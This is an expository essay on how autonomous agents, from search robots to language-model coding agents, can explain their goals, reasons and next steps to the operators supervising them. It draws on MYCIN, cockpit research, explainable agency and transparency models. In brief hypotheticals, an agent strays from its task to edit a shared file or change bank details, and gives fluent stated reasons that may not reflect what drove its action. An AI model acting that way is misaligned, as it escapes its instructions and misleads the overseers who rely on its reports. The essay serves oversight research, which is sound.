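# Explaining autonomous agents to their human operators while they work

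## Agents, operators and the explanations that pass between them

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may be a robot, a planning program, a learned controller, or a language model with access to software tools. The operator is the person who supervises one or more agents during a task and can correct, stop or replace them. A runtime explanation is an account of what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next, given while the operator can still act on the information. Computer scientists have worked on programs that explain themselves since the 1970s. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, came to the subject through their work on aircraft cockpits.

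Suppose an earthquake has damaged part of a town. One operator at a console supervises four ground robots that are looking for survivors. Robot 3 has orders to search a two-storey building, but it stops ten metres short of the door. The other three keep moving, and any of them may need attention soon. The operator has a few seconds to decide whether to leave Robot 3 alone, send it a correction, drive it by remote control or assign the building to another robot.

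The right choice depends on why Robot 3 stopped, but the camera picture shows only that it is standing still. If the gas sensor reads above its limit, nothing that makes sparks should go near the door. If Robot 3 is waiting for Robot 2, which carries the thermal camera, intervening would disrupt a sensible arrangement. But if the software has mistaken a shadow for a hole in the ground, the operator should drive the robot in at once, because someone may be lying inside.

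### The vocabulary of the case

A goal is the state of affairs that an agent works to bring about, here a building with every room searched. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to achieve the goal, such as driving to the door, entering, mapping the ground floor and climbing the stairs. A policy is a rule, often learned, by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. An agent that has only a policy may have no readable list of upcoming steps.

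*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) sorts agents in roughly this way. Deliberative agents keep a model of the world and predict the results of their actions. Reactive agents respond to sensor input one action at a time, and the review includes controllers trained by trial and error without a world model in this group. Hybrid agents do both. Robot 3 is presumably a hybrid, since it plans its route and also brakes by reflex. The answer to "why did it stop?" therefore depends on whether the stop came from a revised plan, which has a purpose and a next step, or from the reflex, which has a trigger and perhaps no next step.

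Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator watching four robots has only partial situation awareness. A mental model is the person's idea of how the robot works, including what it can sense, what makes it stop and where it tends to go wrong. Situation awareness becomes outdated within seconds, whereas people carry a mental model from one mission to the next, along with any mistakes in it. Workload is the mental effort that the task demands, and reading an explanation adds to it.

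Reliance is whether the operator goes along with the agent's behaviour or advice. Overreliance is going along with it when it is wrong, such as leaving Robot 3 parked in front of a shadow. Driving the robot by hand into leaking gas would be the opposite error, overriding the agent when it is right. An explanation that reduces one of these errors by causing more of the other is not clearly helpful.

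The usual argument for having one person supervise several robots, given by Sado and colleagues, is that the team should get more done, and that robots able to act semi-independently leave the person free to supervise more of them. But this autonomy also takes the supervisor away from the details needed to judge any one robot. In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) list problems that can arise when people work alongside automation, including lost situation awareness, complacency, excessive trust and automation surprises.

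They also describe two ways for a machine to protect people from bad decisions. Under soft protection, the machine warns and explains, and the human can override it. Under hard protection, it blocks the dangerous action. If the builders of Robot 3 had chosen hard protection, the robot would not enter the gas whatever the operator did, which would be excellent with a working sensor but very frustrating with a broken one. Soft protection leaves the decision to the operator, so a great deal depends on how good the warning is.

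### Programs that justified their advice

The first line of research behind these explanations began with MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It worked through if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. As its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that printing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

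*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a sample consultation with the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN first restates the question as it has interpreted it, then answers that the information will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists what the consultation has already established, such as the organism's shape and the result of its gram stain, and prints the rule that would apply if the infection began outside the hospital. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, and MYCIN explains that the category helps to identify the organism. HOW moves down instead. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier question.

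MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept what its builders called a history tree, a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, and why any rule had failed. The rule it printed was the one it was running, so nobody had to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards.

Scott and colleagues also distinguished a "reasoning status checker", which answered questions about the current line of reasoning during a consultation, from a more general question answerer, which covered all of the program's knowledge and could also work after the program had given its advice. The status checker is a direct precursor of runtime explanation. MYCIN paused whenever it asked a question, so the physician could type WHY repeatedly while nothing else changed, whereas Robot 3's battery drains while the operator reads. Scott and colleagues point out that the user of a program that never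 pauses for input has no chance to ask questions while it runs, unless someone builds a way to interrupt it.

The MYCIN group eventually had five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The group justified persuasion by arguing that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do with the advice, so they must understand it and sometimes need convincing that it is right. Explanations for a supervisor of robots need a different emphasis, because an explanation designed to win agreement will also persuade the operator when the agent is wrong, which is when the operator most needs a good explanation. G. A. Gorry, whose 1973 essay the group credits as a major influence, gave a better reason. He wanted the program to lay out its steps and facts so that an expert could find and correct any that were wrong.

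The group acknowledged several shortcomings in MYCIN's answers. The program could often cite a rule but not explain why it held, and it had no model of dialogue. A simple question could also mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come before. "Why did you stop?" is ambiguous in the same way. The operator might be asking why the robot stopped at all, why it stopped here and not at the door, or why it stopped when Robot 1 drove over the same kind of ground ten minutes ago.

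### The cockpit

Pilots came to the problem as operators who had to work alongside the machine. In the 1980s airlines introduced aircraft whose computers could manage much of the flight. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, spent three years studying crews who flew one of these aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two US airlines. His NASA report, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, covers the crews' opinions, experiences, training, errors and workload. The questions he heard from pilots became the field's shorthand: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

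Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* reports that the equipment worked "as advertised", with high reliability, but that the pilots' work had changed. They did less by hand and more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring, with openings for new and more serious kinds of human error. Many pilots worried that they would grow complacent. A reliable machine can therefore still leave its supervisor less able to catch the rare case in which it goes wrong, and this applies to Robot 3 as well as to an autopilot.

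Human-factors researchers mainly used displays to explain automated systems to their operators. When they turned from autopilots to agents, they adopted the term "transparency" for how much of an agent's goals, reasoning and predictions its display shows the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, organised transparency into levels.

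### Explainable agency

Meanwhile a few AI researchers were building agents that acted over time and could explain what they had done. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described Debrief, a system attached to a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission the user could pick an event, such as the decision to start using weapons, and ask for the reason. Debrief recalled the situation, reran the decision with one feature removed at a time, and gave as the reason the features whose removal changed the outcome. Johnson chose this method because printed rule traces had not worked well, since they contained too much programming detail and too little about the domain.

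van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, did something similar for a US Army training game in which the player commands a company of about 120 simulated soldiers. Their system has a fair claim to have given "explainable AI" its name. The trouble it addressed will be familiar to anyone who has managed people. The player gives an order to a platoon, the software breaks it into smaller and smaller tasks, reflexes such as taking cover cut in, and what an individual soldier ends up doing may bear little visible relation to the order. Players could then feel that their orders did nothing, or blame the software for their own bad plans. The remedy was to let the player click on a soldier and put questions to him. van Lent and colleagues mention that such explanations could come during execution or after the fact. The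 ones they built came in the review after the mission.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave this scattered work a name and a specification. Explainable agency is the general ability of an autonomous agent to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. One of their motivating cases is a military robot that has abandoned a high-priority goal to pursue another, whose commander would like to know why. They require four abilities of such an agent, here applied to Robot 3:

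1. It must explain choices made in planning. Robot 3 should be able to state which approaches to the building it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it took.
2. It must report what it did, at whatever level of detail the person wants, and connect those actions to its goals, plans and inferences. "Searched two houses, now at the third" is one level. A list of every turn is another.
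3. It must say how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. Robot 3 expected clean air and measured gas, so it halted and began to look for another entrance. On request it should also say what would have been better in hindsight, and what it would have done had things gone differently.
4. It must put all this in terms the person knows. The internal code can look like anything, but what comes out should speak of beliefs, goals and activities, with the option to ask for more detail.

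Langley and colleagues argue that an agent needs three components to support these abilities: a way to represent its choices and the criteria behind them, an episodic memory that stores these along with the options it rejected, and a way to find the relevant part of that memory when someone asks. MYCIN's history tree is a small version of such a memory. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements, but they thought most of the technology already existed.

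They acknowledge that an agent can have these abilities and still use them badly, so they also propose tests. People could rate how clear the agent's answers are and how much they trust it. Or researchers could check whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict what it will do in new situations. Prediction seems a much better test, because high trust would count as a success on a questionnaire even when the robot has misread a shadow and the trust is misplaced.

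A larger mismatch is that Langley and colleagues had debriefing in mind, whereas the operator at the console needs explanations during the mission. Their agent receives instructions, carries them out with little or no interaction and explains itself afterwards, which they considered far harder than explaining single choices as they arise. That may be true of the record-keeping, but they were comparing their agent with recommender systems, which pose no immediate physical danger. During a mission, a departure from the plan is still unfolding, so the agent can't explain it with hindsight, and the operator may not have time to read a full answer to "which alternatives did you consider?" The four abilities are a good list of what an operator might need to hear, but they don't specify what the agent should explain first or when.

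Later work gave some attention to the listener. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, cites a roadmap that divides explainable agency into three phases: generating an explanation, communicating it and having a person take it in. The communication phase covers what to present and whether to use pictures, sound or gestures. Three of Langley's four abilities belong mostly to generation. Even if Robot 3 explained the gas reading flawlessly, the explanation could still fail in the last phase because the operator was looking at Robot 1.

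### Language models as agents

Agents built on language models have since brought the operator's problem to people who have never sat at a control console, such as programmers, accountants and office managers. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out step by step, reading files, searching, running commands, editing code or filling in forms. The language model is itself the system that needs explaining here, whereas Kong and colleagues treat language models as a way to write explanations of some other system.

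Say a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test in a payment program. A few minutes later, the agent starts to edit a configuration file that several other programs share. The programmer has to judge whether that file is the real source of the fault or the agent has strayed from the task, and then let it continue, correct it, or stop it and do the job by hand. The programmer may well have three more agents running in other windows. Similarly, an office agent that was supposed to match invoices to payments might be about to change a supplier's bank details. The choices are the same as with Robot 3, but the problem is harder to notice, because a halted robot draws attention and an agent that has misunderstood its task can go on producing orderly-looking work.

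MYCIN's builders had to write special code to turn a rule into an English sentence. A language-model agent leaves a trace, the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasons, which can easily run to more pages than anyone will read while the work is going on. MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, whereas a language model generates a reason such as "I am editing this file because the test depends on it" in the same way as any other text. The reason can therefore be fluent and relevant but wrong about what led to the edit, and the programmer has to decide whether to believe it before the command runs.

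## How explaining an agent at work differs from explaining a model's internals

When an agent starts editing the shared configuration file, its programmer wants to know why, and three quite different things could be taken as an answer.

The agent could report that it traced the failing test to a time-out in that file, that it is raising the limit from 5 seconds to 30, and that it will then rerun the test. This is a runtime explanation, and the programmer can read it in time to stop the edit.

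A developer could instead treat the edit command as a finished output and ask which parts of the input produced it. This is post-hoc model explanation, and its best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results around that one case. SHAP divides credit for the output among the parts of the input using Shapley values, a game theory formula for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Both give the developer a ranked list of words, perhaps with "failing" near the top and "please" near the bottom.

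A researcher could also study the network's internals, which include its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The results can be strange. For example, researchers found that a small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2) used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves, while a person would use something like carrying.

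Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers use attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP to ask why a model made a particular decision, and study mechanisms to ask how a model solves a general class of problems. The programmer instead needs to decide whether to let the edit go ahead.

| | Runtime explanation | Post-hoc model explanation | Interpretability of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | An agent's current course of action: goal, grounds, next steps | One output of a trained model | What the parts of a network represent and compute |
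| To whom | The operator | Developers, auditors, people whom the decision affects | Researchers and auditors of models |
| When | While the operator can still act | After the output | Mostly in the laboratory, before or after use |
| In what vocabulary | Plans, obstacles, things in the task | Input features and their scores | Features, circuits, activations |
| What counts as success | The operator decides better | The scores are stable and match what moves the output | Changing a part changes the behaviour as predicted |

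The bottom row needs some qualification. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, measured stability on two small programs that sort job adverts into IT jobs and others. They changed the adverts slightly and checked whether the ranking of important words stayed the same, which doesn't show whether the ranking is useful. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 means an unchanged ranking.

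Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a model's internals as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour or reach some other practical goal, which could include an operator's goal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study mechanisms share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so the borders between the columns are approximate.

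### After the output, or after the mission

The phrase "post hoc" causes confusion because people use it in two senses. Machine-learning researchers use it for explanations produced after a model has given its output. Sado and colleagues point out that such an explanation need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. People who work with robots often use the phrase for explanations given after the mission, as in a debriefing.

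An explanation can be computed after the output it explains and still reach the operator in time to be useful during the mission. Suppose that Robot 3 classifies a shadow as a hole, and within half a second software shows the operator a heat map of the pixels that led to the classification. Conversely, a robot might store the reasons it acted on for each decision but report them only the next morning, when the operator can no longer do anything with them.

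*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, June 2026) divides up the time differently. The review covers machines and software that adjust themselves as conditions change. It counts three kinds of explanation as "runtime": real-time explanations, which run alongside the behaviour; post-action explanations, which come slightly later but still serve their purpose; and forensic explanations, which may need a long analysis after a complex failure. The term is used more narrowly here, since a forensic report on yesterday's collision comes too late for the operator.

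Beyer and colleagues define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". An explanation of behaviour must contain the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps that make up the behaviour. For Robot 3 these would be the gas reading, the rule against entering above the limit, and the halt followed by a search for another entrance. "Because of the gas" would not qualify on its own, since it leaves out what the robot did. They contrast this with an explanation of a model, which sets out the model's general capabilities and limitations. A system can still count as self-explaining if a separate component produces the explanations, provided that component is part of the larger system.

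Only 24 of the 105 papers in the review meet the definition, and many of those describe concepts or early prototypes. Beyer and colleagues left out every method based on LIME or SHAP, because a ranking of features leaves the reader to work out the reason. They also left out plain logs and most simplified stand-in models, because somebody still has to turn these into an explanation for a particular audience. An operator might want an even stricter definition, since this one does not require the system to report what it will do next, although Beyer and colleagues include future actions in their description of an ideal system.

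### The argument for a separate field

Is this a field of its own, or just explainable AI with a stopwatch? The case for a separate field goes like this:

1. The operator has to decide during the task whether to let the agent continue, correct it or take over.
2. That decision turns on the agent's goals, its grounds for acting and its next steps.
3. A description of the model's internals does not supply these in time, or in terms that the operator can use.
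4. So runtime explanation needs its own methods and its own tests.

Much supervision doesn't happen live. The programmer could let the agent finish, then review the changes and undo the bad ones. An office could decide in advance that no agent may touch bank details. When work is easy to undo, these methods are probably better than reading explanations all afternoon. They fail when damage is hard to reverse or slow to appear. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mistake in perception can constrain an agent's reasoning two steps later, influence its choice of tool at the fourth step, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh. Rules made in advance cover only the dangers somebody anticipated. The premise therefore holds for only part of supervision, including the case of the damaged building with people inside.

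An operator may need an agent's reasons even when it has a good track record. If Robot 3's stops have been justified 97 times out of 100, it is usually sensible to leave it alone when it stops. But that percentage combines stops for gas with stops for shadows, and the operator has to judge the current stop. There is some evidence from driving that reasons matter. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, cite research in which drivers of semi-autonomous cars preferred "Obstacle ahead" to "The car is braking", and drove better with it. Drivers who got both kinds of message drove most safely. A track record may still be enough where the same decision comes up thousands of times with little difference between cases.

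The claim about internals concerns both time and terms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the time a careful explanation takes. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features showed one for Texas becoming active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

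Evidence in this field is rarely much stronger than that. But making the graph took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt, and it also required training a second, more readable network to imitate the first. A working agent may call its model every few seconds. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of these methods, also describes them as labour-intensive and finds little use of them outside research.

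Schwammberger and Klös give an example of how the right terms for an explanation depend on the audience. A car may brake because its program does not allow a variable b to exceed a constant c. An engineer can use that explanation, but a passenger needs to hear about the traffic rule behind it. The problem is worse for agents because they have many parts. Zhu and colleagues observe that a heat map identifies pixels, attention weights identify words, and a log lists actions, and that there is no common unit for combining these to find the cause of a failure.

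They also explain why SHAP does not carry over to an agent's modules. SHAP compares the results for every subset of the parts, and n parts have 2<sup>n</sup> subsets. An agent with perception, planning, reasoning and tool use has 16, most of which make no sense, since a planner without perception has nothing to plan about. Some of what the operator wants to know, such as why the building was assigned to Robot 3 and not to Robot 2, may not be inside any single robot.

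Chaduvula and colleagues tested the contrast in an experiment. Their language-model agents changed airline bookings through software tools or looked things up on the web. A separate language model read the trace of each run, without knowing the outcome, and marked six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool. In the airline tasks, it found that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then fitted a simple model that predicted success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. This ranked the faults sensibly across all the runs but did not show where or how a particular run had gone wrong.

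The result fits the argument, but the comparison was uneven. SHAP was applied to six marks that the reader of the traces had already produced, not to the agent's language model, so it could hardly recover details that the marks left out. The samples were also small, with only 50 airline tasks and 33 web tasks, of which the web agent completed 2. Traces seem to contain the right kind of information, but because all the analysis took place after the runs, the experiment doesn't show whether an operator could get it in time.

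### Putting the internals on the operator's screen

Findings about a model's internals can also be used outside the laboratory. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a display that showed chatbot users, in real time, how the model internally represented them. Lay people could read the display, and they noticed subtle biases, for instance about socioeconomic status, that the designers had not anticipated. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English.

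Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a model's activations without having to ask a question. They train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward for the description. Their pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

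Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, plain-English descriptions of its activations already pointed to "rabbit" as the closing rhyme, so the plan was readable before the model carried it out. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The model then dropped "rabbit" about half the time, usually ending on "mouse" or "house" instead. In another case, a model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer, and the descriptions pointed to the cached answer. An operator would want to know when an agent ignores a tool's result in this way.

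So the claim that a model's internals can be described only in unusable terms looks much weaker than it did a few years ago. The remaining problem is reliability, because the descriptions contain false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the rate of such errors does not fall with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with this by reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and checking their conclusions with other methods. An auditor has time for that, but a theme is of little use to an operator who needs to know which file the agent is about to overwrite.

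Šekrst and Geld argue, more fundamentally, that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The method also reads only one layer of the network.

It is also unclear how much people would do with such a display. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a study in which about 80 people designed chatbots, some of them with a visualisation of the model's internals. Those with the visualisation sent an average of 8.2 messages and wrote 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 9.1 messages and 1.58 versions for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. This suggests that access to internals may not change what people do, but the evidence is weak because message counts are a poor measure of whether the chatbots got better.

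The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Operators cannot currently rely on a model's internals alone to learn an agent's goals, its reasons for acting and its next steps, though that may change. If it does, activation readings will become another source for runtime explanations, like the gas sensor, and someone will still have to choose which readings to show an operator who is also watching three other robots. The case for wholly separate methods is therefore weak.

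The case for separate tests is stronger, because predicting a network's behaviour after a month of analysis is a different test from predicting Robot 3's next move after ten seconds. Someone could pass either test and fail the other. This difference remains even if all explanations are judged as Zhu and colleagues would judge them, by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, whatever their accuracy about internals. The two fields also have little to borrow from each other, since Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanation and *Unboxing the Black Box* reports no accepted measures for explanations of internals.

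### Two networks with one plan, one network with two goals

If a spare robot replaced Robot 3, it could run a network of a different design and still behave the same way. Given the same orders and gas reading, it would stop at the same spot and start to look for another entrance. Like Robot 3, it would have gone in if the reading had been normal. A correct runtime explanation of Robot 3 would then be correct, word for word, for the spare, but a correct description of Robot 3's internals would be wrong about the spare. People and networks can do modular addition by different methods and reach the same sums, which suggests that such a case is realistic.

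It is hard to know whether two robots act for the same reasons. Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which image models recognised elephants by the texture of the hide, where people rely more on the shape. The difference doesn't matter on an ordinary photograph, but the models and people may well disagree about an elephant-shaped object with the wrong skin. Two robots share their reasons only if they would also act alike in relevant cases that have not come up yet, and the operator can't check that from what they have done so far. Šekrst and Geld note that no test of outputs can distinguish two mechanisms whose outputs always agree. This is mostly not a problem for the operator, who has to deal only with what the robots do, but whoever approves the robots before the mission has a good reason to examine their internals.

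Two agents running the same model can need different explanations because their goals differ. For example, a programmer tells one agent to repair a failing test, and a colleague tells another to find out why the test fails without changing anything. Both agents open the configuration file. Their weights are identical, so no description of the weights can distinguish them. The runtime explanations have to differ, because editing the file would be the natural next step for the first agent but would violate the second agent's instructions.

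This argument works for weights but is weaker for activations. In a toy setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which the model would be rewarded for even numbers and edited it so that the model would be penalised for them instead. Steering the model with the difference between the two versions changed its answers, so something in the activations evidently reflects what the model is currently trying to get. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new line in the prompt. In that case, the result would show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards. Even so, a good enough reading of activations might well distinguish the two agents.

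### Accounts that fit no column neatly

Some methods explain an agent's behavior from the outside, in time for its operator to use the explanation. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses only the agent's observed states and actions. The system learns a compact representation of the agent's behavior and passes it to a language model, which writes the explanation and answers follow-up questions. It works for any kind of agent because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions. In user studies, its explanations were as helpful as those of a human expert.

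Such an account, when read during a mission, is a runtime explanation by every point in the table, but it is also post hoc in the machine-learning sense. "Robot 3 stops when its gas reading passes the limit" could accurately summarize the last forty stops and still be false of this one, if the shadow fell across the doorway just as the reading passed the limit and the robot stopped because of the shadow.

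Schwammberger and Klös propose extracting explanation models from the formal specification that engineers used to design and verify the system. The causes in an explanation then come from the design, which is a firmer basis than a guess about behaviour. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues more generally that an agent needs a model of its own decision-making purely to explain itself, and that this model may be only an approximation. If that is right, some difference between an agent's explanation and how it made the decision is normal, even in a well-built agent, and it is more interesting to ask how large the difference is.

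The language-model agent is harder to classify. Its stated reason for editing the file reaches the programmer in time and in the right vocabulary, but it is also model output, so a developer could run SHAP on it as on any other sentence. Chaduvula and colleagues call such reasoning traces necessary but insufficient. They propose comparing each stated intention with the action, the tool's output and the resulting change of state, and flagging every mismatch. This would catch an agent that announces a test and never runs it, but would miss one that does what it announced for a reason other than the one it gave.

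### Langley's question

Langley (2019) argues in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* that when an agent's own decision procedure is not interpretable, a plausible rationalisation after the fact is not a legitimate explanation. He holds that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, so agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate. Opaque policies learned from large training sets do not meet this requirement.

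This would disqualify Zhang's system and nearly every agent that now runs on a language model. Langley grants that people's retrospective reports are "seldom perfect" but says they often give important insight into the decision. A critic could ask for the same tolerance towards machines. An operator would be foolish to refuse an outside account that predicts Robot 3's next move nine times out of ten.

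In the tenth case, however, a system that composes plausible reasons will compose one for the shadow as readily as for the gas ("stopped to avoid a hazard"), and the operator will leave the robot where it is. Still, Langley's ban is too strict for the agents that people now supervise. A more workable rule would be to show the operator whether the agent stored the reason when it made the decision or something else inferred it from the agent's behaviour.

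## What an operator needs to be told, and when

Even if Robot 3 stored its true reasons for every decision, the operator would not have time to read them all while three other robots were moving. Someone has to choose what to show on the screen, how much of it, and when. A good starting point for choosing the content is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014.

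The agent should give its operator information for each of the three steps of situation awareness, from what is happening to what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) sorts this information into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its predictions, including the likely consequences and the chance of success. The original model puts uncertainty in level 3, but later experiments display it separately.

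Robot 3's display could look like this for each of the three possible causes of its halt:

| | Gas at the door | Waiting for Robot 2 | Shadow mistaken for a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: status, goal, plan | Halted. Goal: search both floors. Next: look for another entrance | Halted. Goal: search both floors. Next: enter with Robot 2 | Halted. Goal: search both floors. Next: look for a way round |
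| Level 2: reasoning | Gas reading above limit. Rule: no entry above limit | Smoke inside. Only Robot 2 has a thermal camera | Hole across the path, too wide to cross |
| Level 3: prediction | Rear door in 3 minutes, battery 54% on arrival | Robot 2 here in 4 minutes | No way round likely. Building stays unsearched |
| Uncertainty | Sensor passed its self-test | Robot 2 may be 2 minutes late | Hole 55% certain: one camera, no depth reading |

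Level 1 shows the operator what Robot 3 is doing but gives little help in judging whether it is right. Level 2 is probably enough for the gas and for the wait. In the last column, the reasoning looks equally sensible whether the robot has detected a real hole or a shadow, and only the bottom row gives the operator grounds to take over. That row is useful only if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is realistic. If the robot reports 98% certainty about a hole that is really a shadow, the full display will mislead the operator more than an empty one would.

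Each level of a person's situation awareness builds on the one before, but the levels of SAT are independent, so a designer could show an agent's predictions without its reasons. For an operator watching four robots, a prediction such as "rear door in 3 minutes" may be the most useful line on the screen.

Real displays do not divide information as neatly as the table does. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a display for a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At level 1, the soldiers saw the robot's location, goal and remaining resources, and what it had detected around it. Level 2 added an icon for the main "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time. Level 3 added its predicted arrival time and resource use. A fourth version put halos around the icons of detected objects to show uncertainty.

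The levels overlap here. The level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to belong to level 2. The halos showed uncertainty about current conditions, whereas the original model attaches uncertainty to predictions. The halos seem the better idea because Robot 3's problem is its estimate of the ground in front of it, which error bars on arrival times alone would not show.

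More detail can also hurt. An agent that advised on convoy routes helped somewhat by giving its reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), but much of the benefit disappeared when it also gave the age of the information.

### What the agent needs to know about the operator

Level 2 also lets the operator correct the agent's reasoning. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues imagine an agent whose plan respects three constraints, and an operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint, but only if the display lists it. Similarly, if the fire brigade has just radioed that the air at the door is safe, the operator needs to see that gas is holding Robot 3 back.

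This led them to extend the model so that transparency runs in both directions. The agent shows its goals, reasoning and predictions, and the person supplies theirs. Both also keep track of which tasks belong to the person, which belong to the agent, and which need both. The extended model treats the agent's decision as a loop, in which the choice of plan limits the outcomes the agent can predict, and a failed prediction sends it back to replan. In their example, a vehicle expects to reach a road sign but gets stuck in a mud puddle, so getting out becomes its new goal. The person can intervene at any point in the loop by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or supplying a better prediction.

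For Robot 3 this would mean knowing at least three things about the operator:

1. The operator is driving Robot 1 by hand, so anything that isn't urgent should wait.
2. The operator has taken over the choice of entrance, so Robot 3 shouldn't start for the rear door on its own.
3. The operator wants the ground floor searched first, because a neighbour heard knocking there.

The mule's display had made a small start by showing the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing. If it showed them resting when they were under fire, they could see the mistake but couldn't yet correct it through the display. The extension was an untested proposal when it appeared.

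Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues considered a chat box for talking to the agent, and noted that it would need either a well-trained person or an agent that was good at reading ordinary language. Language-model agents now read ordinary language well, so this is less of an obstacle. Typing still takes time, though, and keeping four robots informed of the operator's plans adds to the operator's work. The robots could reduce that work by inferring some of this information, for instance from which robot the operator is steering, but they could then misread the operator's plans as well as their surroundings.

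### Before, during or after the act

Explaining an action beforehand lets the operator prevent it, which matters most when the action is hard to undo, such as overwriting a shared file. The drawback is that the operator hears the agent's view before forming their own. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment on flight planning in which the software made a poor recommendation. Of the participants who saw the recommendation before exploring the problem on their own, 36% chose it.

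Some actions happen too fast to explain beforehand. If Robot 3 brakes by reflex, it can explain why just after it stops, which is soon enough for the operator to decide what happens next. During a long action, such as a twenty-minute search, an explanation helps the operator notice when events depart from the plan. An explanation after the mission can still improve the operator's mental model for the next mission.

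Something also has to trigger the explanation. Beyer and colleagues found systems that explain continuously, systems that wait for a request, and systems that respond to an event such as an anomaly. Continuous explanation is always available, but people may overlook the important part among all the rest. Explanation on request avoids overloading the operator, but it fails when the operator doesn't realise that anything needs explaining, for example when a robot heads for the wrong building without any sign of trouble. Event triggers seem a sensible compromise, provided that the agent can recognise which of its actions would surprise a person. Beyer and colleagues list automatic timing among the open research problems.

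### Explaining a plan piece by piece

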